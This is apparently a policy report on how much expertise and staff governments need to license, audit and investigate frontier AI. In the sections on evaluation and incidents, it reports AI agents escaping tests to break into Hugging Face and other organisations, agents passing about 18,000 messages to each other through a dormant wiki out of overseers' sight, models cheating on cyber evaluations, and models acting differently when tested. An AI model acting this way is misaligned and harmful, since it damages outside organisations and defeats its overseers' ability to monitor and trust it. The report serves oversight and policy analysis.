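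The company, or a firm it hires, tests the model first, following a technical standard published in 2024. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination and privacy. It draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Officials then test the service themselves. The *Financial Times* (2024), in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, reported that staff in the CAC's local offices put batches of questions to each model and reviewed its training data.

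By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services, 238 of them in that year. If each of those 238 had taken the 120 person-weeks in the illustration above, the work would have occupied about 635 full-time reviewers for the year. The CAC presumably spends far less time on each one. It can do so because provincial offices share the work, the companies do most of the testing, and the standard gives percentages that an official can check without understanding how the model works.

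China's system shows that a state can license AI services in large numbers if the standard is simple enough. It provides much less evidence about licensing for catastrophic risk. An official can recognise a politically unacceptable sentence by reading it, but can't tell from reading an answer whether it would help someone build a weapon, or whether the model behaved well because it was being tested. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally.

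### Objections and replies

Besides the lack of standards and the work of ongoing supervision, Guha and colleagues worried that licensing would protect the large companies already in the market, which can afford the paperwork.

The proposals of 2026 partly answer the worry about workload. An office that deals with five or ten very rich companies has a manageable task. The FRONTIER bill would also let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds, but not lower them, if they covered too many companies. High thresholds spare small firms too, although they don't help a newcomer that has just grown past them. The developer would pay for the evidence, as drug companies pay for trials. A company that can't release its model without a licence also has a strong reason to help develop good tests, which it would not have if it could release the model anyway.

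Defenders of licensing can also point out that the FDA did not begin with its present staff or standards. It had 11 doctors reviewing drugs when it kept thalidomide off the market. The reply has merit, but those doctors had learned from their medical training how to read a study of a drug's effects. An AI office starting in 2027 would be hiring people to apply methods that researchers were still inventing. That part of Guha and colleagues' objection still holds, and it supports beginning with a narrow licence, perhaps only for biological and cyber risks, where tests are most developed.

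### Capture through lack of expertise

A weak licensing office may begin to serve the companies it regulates, which is worse than working slowly. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2013) define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. By that definition, an honest mistake by an ignorant official isn't capture, but ignorance makes capture easier.

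A reviewer who can't rerun a developer's tests has to ask the company to explain odd results. Nobody in the office can write a reasoned objection to the explanation, and a refusal without reasons would lose in court, so doubtful cases end in approval. This can happen even if nobody takes a bribe and the company believes its own explanation. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), by the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, describes a related problem in which companies can send an agency so much technical material that only the industry has the resources to work through it.

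Regulatory capture does more damage under licensing than under disclosure. A captured office can officially approve a dangerous model, and the company can then show that approval to customers and courts. The office can also delay licenses for the company's competitors.

Evidence that this happens in AI policy is still mostly opinion. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry gains influence. Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 named advocacy, and nine named information management, the channel closest to the one described here. Companies can also shape the law before any regulator exists. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, calling it much weaker than FRONTIER. Axios reported that when Amodei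 published the November outline, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", though its measures would also bind Anthropic.

A regulator with expert staff can still be captured. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although its own statisticians and nearly all of its outside advisers thought the evidence inadequate. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely the agency had worked with the manufacturer. The experts lost the argument, but they had put their objections in writing, so outsiders could see that something had gone wrong. An office without such experts would have left no record of a disagreement.

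Independent experts are hard to hire because most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them or hope to. The July FRONTIER bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and would have Congress's auditors report on this every year. The official summary lists no similar safeguard for the Under Secretary's staff. A ban on industry experience would leave the office with few qualified applicants. Rules on shareholdings and later jobs would exclude fewer experts but make the posts harder to fill at government pay.

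## What third-party evaluation asks of evaluators and of the state

Two of the three frontier AI bills in Washington rely on private verifiers. This seems to solve the problem of hiring reviewers, because private firms can pay market salaries and charge the developer. It works if there are enough competent evaluators, if developers give them enough access and time, if the evaluators are independent of the developers, and if somebody in government can tell a good report from a bad one.

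### Kinds of audit and levels of access

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tries to work out who should audit advanced AI and how many people it would take. It separates three kinds of audit. A governance audit covers how the company manages risk, including who signs off a release, how staff rank the dangers, and what they would do in an emergency. The auditor mostly reads documents and interviews people. A security audit checks whether an outsider could steal the company's models or data, for example by trying to break into its network. A model evaluation tests the model itself. It may be an automatically scored benchmark, or weeks of adversarial testing in which experts try to make the model help with a task such as a cyberattack.

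Passing one kind of audit is only weak evidence that a company would pass the others. A company can follow its procedures perfectly and still release a model with a dangerous ability that those procedures don't test for.

Evaluators also need different amounts of access. With black-box access, they can only send the model queries and read its answers. If it refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, they can't easily tell whether it lacks the information or has been trained to refuse. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers all the internals, including the weights, so evaluators can retrain the model to stop refusing and then test whether it can answer. Developers worry that the weights will leak, so one compromise, "de facto" white-box access, lets evaluators run tests on the internals without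 taking a copy. These terms come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

Even demanding proposals can be vague about what kind of access auditors would get. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, one of the five proposals that Narayanan and colleagues compared, would give independent auditors "full API and data access". An API lets other programs send queries to a model, so these auditors might still have only black-box access to the model, along with a lot of information about its data.

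### How much work an audit takes

Stein and colleagues sent a worksheet to people who audit advanced AI and got 11 replies: three from AI companies, three from regulators' teams, two from universities and three from non-profits. The table adds up their ranges for the separate tasks, assuming AI risks turn out to be high. It leaves out audits of training data.

| Audit | Main evidence | Access to the model | Work for one model |
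|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Documents and interviews | None | About 1 to 9 person-months |
| Security | Attempted break-ins and drills | None | About 3.5 to 9 person-months |
| Model | Benchmarks, adversarial tests and studies of users | From queries to full internals | About 47 to 430 person-months |

Four open-ended tasks account for nearly all the work on the model: adversarial testing by experts, building tools around the model to draw out its abilities, studying how people behave when they use it, and estimating its effects on society. Each would take an estimated 10 to 100 people a full month. A range that wide suggests that nobody really knew, and the replies date from early 2024. Evaluating twenty models a year, the number in the licensing example, would occupy roughly 80 to 700 people full-time. That example needed only 53 reviewers because it allowed 120 person-weeks per model,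 or about 28 person-months. That may be enough to judge a developer's evidence, but it is well below what Stein and colleagues' experts thought collecting the evidence would take.

### The supply of evaluators

Many people can already audit a company's procedures or test its network security for a fee, but far fewer can run open-ended tests on a frontier model. The US government doesn't license such evaluators yet, so there is no federal register from which to count them. The best-known specialists are METR, which tests whether models can act on their own; Apollo Research, which tests for deception; and Irregular, which tests hacking ability. Governments also have their own testers, including UK AISI and CAISI.

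The UK AI Security Institute gives some idea of how much one well-funded body can do. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or about 15 a year, though not necessarily with a full evaluation each time, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It already had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

A small sector also makes independence harder. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test the next model early has a reason not to annoy that developer, even if the developer doesn't pay it. If only two or three organisations can do a particular test, a government can't easily exclude those with ties to the company.

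### Public or private auditors

Stein and colleagues looked at nine existing regimes for guidance on who should audit AI. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical devices, radio equipment, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cyber security of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's rules for large online platforms.

The researchers rated each industry from 1 to 3 on several factors. Four of these make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how much harm could reach outsiders, how hard it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. They also rated market concentration, the rarity of the auditors' skills, and public concern. The ratings rely on rough stand-ins, such as salaries for rare skills and Google News results for public concern. Nuclear cyber security averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43 and accounting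 1.43. Government staff are heavily involved in auditing nuclear plants and aircraft, while private firms audit company accounts.

From these cases they derive three steps for deciding who should do an audit:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If the possible harm is large or poorly understood and the evidence is secret, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could get them efficiently. Private firms can expand faster than a government office, so they suit large numbers of routine audits with little secret information.
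3. Choose the type of auditor that fits those answers.

For AI, this means dividing the work between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies would take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internals and concern critical risks such as weapons. Private firms under public supervision would do most governance and security audits and run standard benchmarks.

This division seems sensible and has some historical support. In several industries, including aviation and medical devices, officials first learned from their own access to companies, which helped them write clearer standards. Private auditors could then take over more of the work.

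The evidence is still thin. The researchers recorded who audits each industry but did not measure how well the auditing works. Aviation, one of their examples of heavy public involvement, is also where FAA engineers misjudged the flight-control software on the Boeing 737. Their average for advanced AI ranges from 1.7 to 2.86, from slightly above credit ratings to above nuclear power. A government can use the three steps only after it has decided for itself how dangerous AI is.

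### Where the estimate of hundreds of staff comes from

Stein and colleagues also used the American regimes to estimate how many auditors a government would need. They scaled each agency to the size of the US generative AI industry, which had revenue of about $25 billion in 2024:

scaled staff = (auditing staff ÷ industry revenue) × $25 billion

The FDA had about 1,207 people evaluating medical devices, in an industry with revenue of about $185 billion. That is 6.54 evaluators per billion dollars of revenue. At the same ratio, an industry the size of AI would have about 163.

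| Regime | Auditing staff | Scaled to AI's revenue | Share of technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cyber security | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 | 40 to 60% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 | 70 to 90% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 | 70 to 90% |
| Power grid cyber security | Under 30 | 250 to 400 | 70 to 90% |
| Advanced AI | Blank | "?" | "?" |

Scaling by market size reverses the order of the first two rows. The FDA has 30 times as many people working on medical devices as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has on cyber security, but the scaled nuclear figure is about ten times larger than the FDA's because the market for protecting nuclear plants from hackers is tiny. The result is very sensitive to the size of that market. The study's appendix lists a market of $0.36 billion and a staff of 36, which works out to 100 people per billion dollars and would mean 2,500 for AI. However,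 the appendix gives the ratio as 66.67 people per billion, which would mean about 1,670.

Stein and colleagues call their figures rough first approximations and warn that the size of the AI industry doesn't necessarily correlate with the demand for audits. The second caveat is a serious problem for the method. If revenue doubles because twice as many people use the same five models, the formula doubles the number of auditors, even though there are no more models to test.

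The inputs are uncertain too. The researchers arrived at the figure of 36 nuclear staff by taking a third of a unit of 108, assuming that the unit divides its people equally among its duties. They based the share of technical staff in the unit on a statement that the agency focuses on recruiting engineers, scientists and security professionals.

For advanced AI, they suggest in the text that a jurisdiction like the US or the EU might need hundreds of auditors, and that how many of them need to be technical depends on how much testing officials do themselves. The worksheet produces a similar estimate without using revenue, at least for 20 models a year. "Hundreds" is therefore a reasonable guess for a government that wants to do the critical tests itself, but the scaled figures in the table add little support for it.

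### What happens when the audited company pays

Competent auditors may still write false reports if the company they audit can replace them. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India, a lower-middle-income country. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed relevant degrees, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

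Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the third-party audit system hardly worked. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 plants. About half of the plants, which the researchers picked at random, got a different system:

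- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the same colleges made unannounced checks at a sample of those plants too.

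In 29 percent of readings under the old system, the auditor reported pollution within the limit when it was above. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 93 percent of plants within the limit, but the figure was 41 percent according to the re-checks. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention.

The new system cut false passes by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations when the plant didn't choose or pay it. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, so the old system's main problem was not a lack of skill.

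Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, the share was below 10 percent. These plants had less reason to clean up, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator had the authority to punish serious violations and used it.

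The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The re-checks were probably also a strong deterrent. One team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and each plant had a 20 percent chance of a re-check. An auditor who invented readings at all 15 therefore had about a 96 percent chance of facing at least one re-check (1 − 0.8^15).

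The lesson applies only partly to AI. A second team can check a measurement of the particles from a chimney by repeating it with the same equipment. No comparable equipment exists for measuring how much a model would help someone build a weapon, so two honest evaluators may disagree. Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat's trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, probably far more than could run the hardest tests on a frontier model.

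The trial is more encouraging about state capacity. Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 plants and could not measure everything itself, but it got far better information after a change in who chose and paid the auditors and with re-checks of a fifth of their readings. The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, that it brought benefits of $7,300. But they also assigned the auditors and raised the money for the fund, so the trial doesn't show that the regulator could have run the system alone. Under both systems, roughly 30 percent of plants filed no audit in a given year, although the official penalty was closure.

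### What a well-staffed public evaluator can do

A public evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for its income, and with enough technical staff it can build its own tests. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in, and tested whether models could break in without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models named in its title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

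Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest of the model's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The median cost was $168. The network, which the institute's staff had to design and secure, presumably cost more. They also have to keep building new networks, because a fixed set of tests would have gone out of date during 2026. In April a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time, and by December two models had beaten its hardest one.

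The test also depended on developers allowing UK AISI to run the models with their cyber safeguards off, which outsiders can't normally do with a model on a company's own servers. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

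### Telling a good report from a bad one

A headline about Zero Energy could mislead an official. Besides the missing safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but it doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company. UK AISI disclosed these limits. If a less careful evaluator left them out, an official without technical staff might not know to ask about them.

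Two competent evaluators can also leave very different impressions of the same model. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63 percent of the "Easy" challenges in a set that uses real software and hardware, 30 percent of the "Medium" ones, 39 percent of the "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones. Someone who read only this report might conclude that the model fails at most difficult tasks, when UK AISI's report alone might have convinced them that it can break into anything. Both sets of results can be right because the tasks differ, so an official needs to understand the tasks to decide what either set means for a release. Officials also need to be careful with the difficulty labels, since the model did better on "Hard" challenges than on "Medium" ones.

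UK AISI reported in 2026 that standard evaluations cap the compute a model can use on a task, and that raising the cap changes the capability they measure. In a study with Irregular, it found that larger compute budgets led to higher success rates on cyber tasks. An evaluation with a low cap can therefore make a model look safer than it is. An official comparing two reports needs to know how much compute each evaluator allowed. An evaluator with three days and a small compute budget may have to report that it doesn't know what the model can do.

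Scores can also mislead when models cheat. In July 2026 AI Security Institute staff reported finding models cheating in all of the institute's cyber evaluations, so someone has to read through what the model did as well as check its final score. The institute also disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it described security improvements and said more work remained. If this can happen at one of the best-equipped evaluators, a government that licenses small private firms to run such tests should also inspect the firms' computers.

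### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois will soon depend on evaluators. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law with such a requirement.

Who may audit matters because "independent" can mean that an auditor is a separate company, that it does no other business with the developer, or that someone other than the developer chooses and pays it. Gujarat's old auditors were separate companies, but that didn't keep their reports honest. If Illinois developers choose and pay their auditors and nobody repeats any of the work, the audits will have the same weakness.

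The difficulty also depends on what the auditors examine. If they only check whether a company followed its own safety procedures and protected its models, accounting and security firms could do most of the auditing. Going by Stein and colleagues' ranges, a governance audit and a security audit would together take about 5 to 18 person-months. If the auditors also have to judge whether the company is right about what its model can do, the work might take ten times as long or more, and the state would be competing for the few organisations that can do it.

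Someone then has to check the auditors. Illinois could do this with a much smaller body than the accounting oversight board that Guha and colleagues suggest as a model. If the law covers five to ten developers, repeating parts of one or two audits a year would match Gujarat's rate of one in five. The state could pay a second team of evaluators to repeat them. It would still need a few technical staff of its own to work out, when the two teams disagree, whether the first auditor was careless, the second had more computing power, or the model cheated.

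## What it takes to make use of incident reports

A lot can go wrong between audits, even yearly ones like those Illinois will require. Incident reporting covers that time. Collecting reports takes little government work, because the developer notices the failure, writes it up and sends it in. This is partly why Guha and colleagues recommended starting with incident reporting. But learning from the reports takes people who can investigate an AI failure, and in summer 2026 a series of incidents tested whether the EU had such people.

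### From a failure to a lesson

| Stage | Who does the work | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The developer | Its monitoring catches the failure, or somebody outside reports it |
| Deciding that it qualifies | The developer's engineers and lawyers | The legal definition covers the failure, and the developer reads it fairly |
| Filing | The developer | Staying silent is riskier than reporting |
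| Sorting | Officials | They can tell a serious report from a trivial one |
| Investigating | Officials or experts they hire | They can get the records and the model, and understand them |
| Lesson or penalty | Officials, courts and other developers | Somebody has the authority to act and a way to warn others |

To receive incident reports, a government needs little more than a form and a secure inbox. The work that follows is harder to estimate, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If an office gets 20 reports a year and spends three person-days sorting each one, sorting takes 60 days, or 12 person-weeks. If five of those reports each need four investigators for ten weeks, the investigations take another 200 person-weeks. At 45 working weeks per person a year, the office needs about five people, and investigations make up 94 percent of their work.

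Five people is a small staff, but they have to be able to work out what an AI agent did over thousands of steps. Incidents also don't arrive evenly. If all five serious incidents happen in the same summer, the office needs 20 investigators at once.

The purpose of the reports also affects who the office should hire. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" uses of AI, lists early warning and accountability among its aims. Early warning requires staff who can compare reports and spot a pattern while it is still forming. Accountability requires evidence that will stand up in court, which takes lawyers and a lot more time.

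### What California, New York and the EU require

In July 2025 only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York passed laws requiring it later that year.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
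| What counts | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its model | Largely the same as California | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
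| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily, sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. It then has to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An official may therefore have to read several documents about a single incident.

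New York's deadline is one-fifth as long as California's, but it runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened, so a company that takes a month to decide can still report on time. With so short a deadline, the first report will contain little. Its main use is to let officials start asking questions, so it is valuable only if someone is available to ask them.

California's Office of Emergency Services mostly coordinates the response to fires, floods and earthquakes, though it also houses the state's cybersecurity centre. New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, and has required them to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours since 2017. It also charges the industries it supervises for its costs, so its new AI office has a more likely source of money than California's office does. Neither state's AI law sets how many people will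 read the reports or what expertise they need, so both laws depend on a capacity that they don't provide for.

California's first official count of incident reports isn't due until 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing an anonymous, aggregated summary each year. There are so few frontier developers that it may be hard to describe an incident in useful detail without revealing which developer it involved.

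### Who found out in summer 2026

On 16 July the AI platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and told the police, but it didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

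Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the most detailed timeline, though it was published on a minor news site. Anthropic stopped all such tests on 23 July. In a review of 141,006 test runs, it found three cases in which its Claude models had got into outside organisations. It told those organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth case.

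The European Commission learned of OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents before the public did. An official told reporters on 31 July that the companies had informed it "bilaterally" (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office could not fine anyone until two days later, so informing the Commission reflects well on the companies, though they may have done it on legal advice.

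Two other OpenAI cases came to light in a less reassuring way.

| Incident | Who brought it to light | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI), July | Hugging Face, without knowing the culprit | A briefing before OpenAI's announcement, and a formal report |
| Three organisations (Anthropic), disclosed in July | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | A briefing before the announcement |
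| German wiki (OpenAI), spring | Outside researchers | A formal report on an undisclosed date, though accounts conflict |
| RubyGems (OpenAI), May | Outside researchers | No formal report by 18 September |

OpenAI's agents spent two months using a dormant German wiki to leave each other about 18,000 messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that neither the company's monitoring nor the AI Office caught it. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company confirmed the incident on 5 September. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, then confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not give the date, so outsiders cannot judge whether it met the requirement to report without "undue delay".

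Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, lists the wiki among the incidents that OpenAI did not report. Regnier's confirmation is probably better evidence, since it came on the record from the body that receives the reports. The article is mainly about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers accused OpenAI's agents of looking for ways to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and fetched public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. If OpenAI believed this, it had a reason not to file a report. The EU's definition leaves a lot of room for such judgements, and the company makes them first.

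These cases don't show how many incidents developers miss or keep quiet about, because nobody outside can count them. But two of the four depended on researchers with no official role, and in a third the victim noticed before the developer had said anything. An office that relied only on developers' reports would have started late on all three. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, and the AI Office has opened a tool for complaints about developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Tips from outsiders need more sorting than company reports because many will be wrong.

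### Why the AI Office sent formal requests

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but it judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October. A company can leave things out of a voluntary document without breaking any law, but it has to answer a formal request. If it doesn't, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also fine a company for an incomplete answer.

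The date of the Commission's requests to AI developers for information is less clear than most accounts suggest. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv in late August that the Commission had just used its new powers for the first time. It had asked some developers, whom Virkkunen did not name, about their security, the access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of their models. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, quoted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Virkkunen listed nearly identical topics. By then Virkkunen had confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The requests described in October may therefore be the August ones or a second batch.

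Four months after the Hugging Face breach, the regulator still seemed to lack basic information about incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a November report that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices since. The same newsletter describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check.

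The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, observed that almost everything known about the Hugging Face breach came from OpenAI. Hugging Face's own records also helped establish what happened, and the evaluation group METR later published an investigation. An official who had only OpenAI's account would have had trouble finding what it left out.

About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and the office can consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. The incidents happened before the Commission's rules for investigating developers were in force. Those rules cover how the Commission gets access to a model, appoints outside experts and runs a case that may end in a fine, and they took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of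 Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

On 6 December, almost five months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not decided whether to open formal proceedings. It might do so in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This is quick compared with the EU's case against X, which took almost two years, but slow for an early warning, because by December both companies had replaced the models involved with stronger ones.

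### Whether the AI Act applies to tests at all

The investigations may fail even with enough staff, because the AI Act may not apply to the incident. It exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market or in service. Testing in real-world conditions isn't exempt, but it is unclear how this rule applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test (MLex, 2026).

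Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that the developer of an escaped agent had put it into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, agrees that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty. According to an anonymous official cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the Commission won't police testing, but the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Officials compared the breach to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

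The facts of the case help the Commission a little, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI therefore had duties for that model whatever the status of the test. But OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this breach was reportable but future ones may not be.

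The Commission's reading is sensible as policy, since the people whose systems an agent breaks into don't care whether it was on sale. But it makes the duty to report depend on the damage. If a developer stops an escaped model before it reaches anyone, there is no effect on the EU market and so, on this reading, nothing to report. Regulators in other industries learn a lot from near misses like that. A developer may also have to decide whether to file before it knows whom its agent has affected. By 1 October, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems, according to Faisal.

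California's law has a different gap. It covers models that a company uses only internally, but most of its definition of an incident requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe (harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage). The Hugging Face breach apparently injured nobody, so it would have to qualify as deception. That requires showing that the model deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, that the test wasn't designed to bring out such behaviour, and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A careful lawyer could argue either side, and an office with no technical staff couldn't tell which was right.

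### What car safety shows about unread evidence

The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has collected reports for decades. Manufacturers have to send it data on deaths and injuries, and drivers can complain to it directly. In 2014 it received about 78,000 complaints. An audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general in 2015 found that one employee did the first sort, getting through about 330 complaints in roughly half of each working day, or about 44 seconds per complaint. Around a tenth went on to eight other screeners, who would each have had about 1,000 a year.

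The agency's worst failure of that period came more from a lack of technical understanding than from the volume of reports. A faulty ignition switch in some General Motors cars could cut power to the airbags while the car was moving. A Wisconsin state trooper had made this connection in a 2007 crash report, which the agency had in its files. Its staff considered a formal investigation that year but decided against it. Congressional investigators later found that the staff hadn't properly understood how the airbags worked. General Motors recalled the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

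AI offices are more likely to repeat this mistake than to receive more reports than they can read. Virkkunen has cited more than 20 documented loss-of-control incidents at frontier laboratories in 2026, according to Faisal, and one person could read 20 reports in a week. But each report is much harder to understand than a complaint about a car, and the evidence connecting two of them may be in different companies' records.

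American aviation has worked on getting people to report in the first place. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send about 100,000 confidential reports a year to a programme that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for and NASA runs. NASA removes the names, and the FAA waives its penalty for most unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. At least two analysts read each report. If each reading took ten minutes, two readings per report would occupy about 18 full-time analysts.

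AI developers get much less protection. The Commission's form makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the body that receives the report can also fine the company. A nonprofit has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, so a developer has good reason to write as little as the law allows. A separate body could receive near-miss reports in confidence, as NASA does, and leave penalties to the regulator. That body would need its own analysts and would have trouble hiding the source of a report when only a few companies could have written it. Individual employees might be easier to protect, since each developer has thousands of them.

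## The staff and powers of AI regulators in high-income countries

When the AI Office began looking into the incidents of summer 2026, it had about 40 people working on AI safety. Whether that is few depends on their duties and on how many such staff other rich governments have. The UK and the United States also have public bodies that examine frontier models. The published figures come from different months, and some bodies publish much more than others.

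| | AI Office (EU) | UK AISI | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140, of whom 71 in the two enforcement units (mid-2026) | About 250 (August 2025) | No recent public count |
| Technical staff | Most of the 40 or so in the safety unit (2026) | About 90 (August 2025), later more than 100 | No recent public count |
| Money | €46.5 million at the start | £100 million at the start, roughly $80 million a year by 2026 | $10 million a year (2026) |
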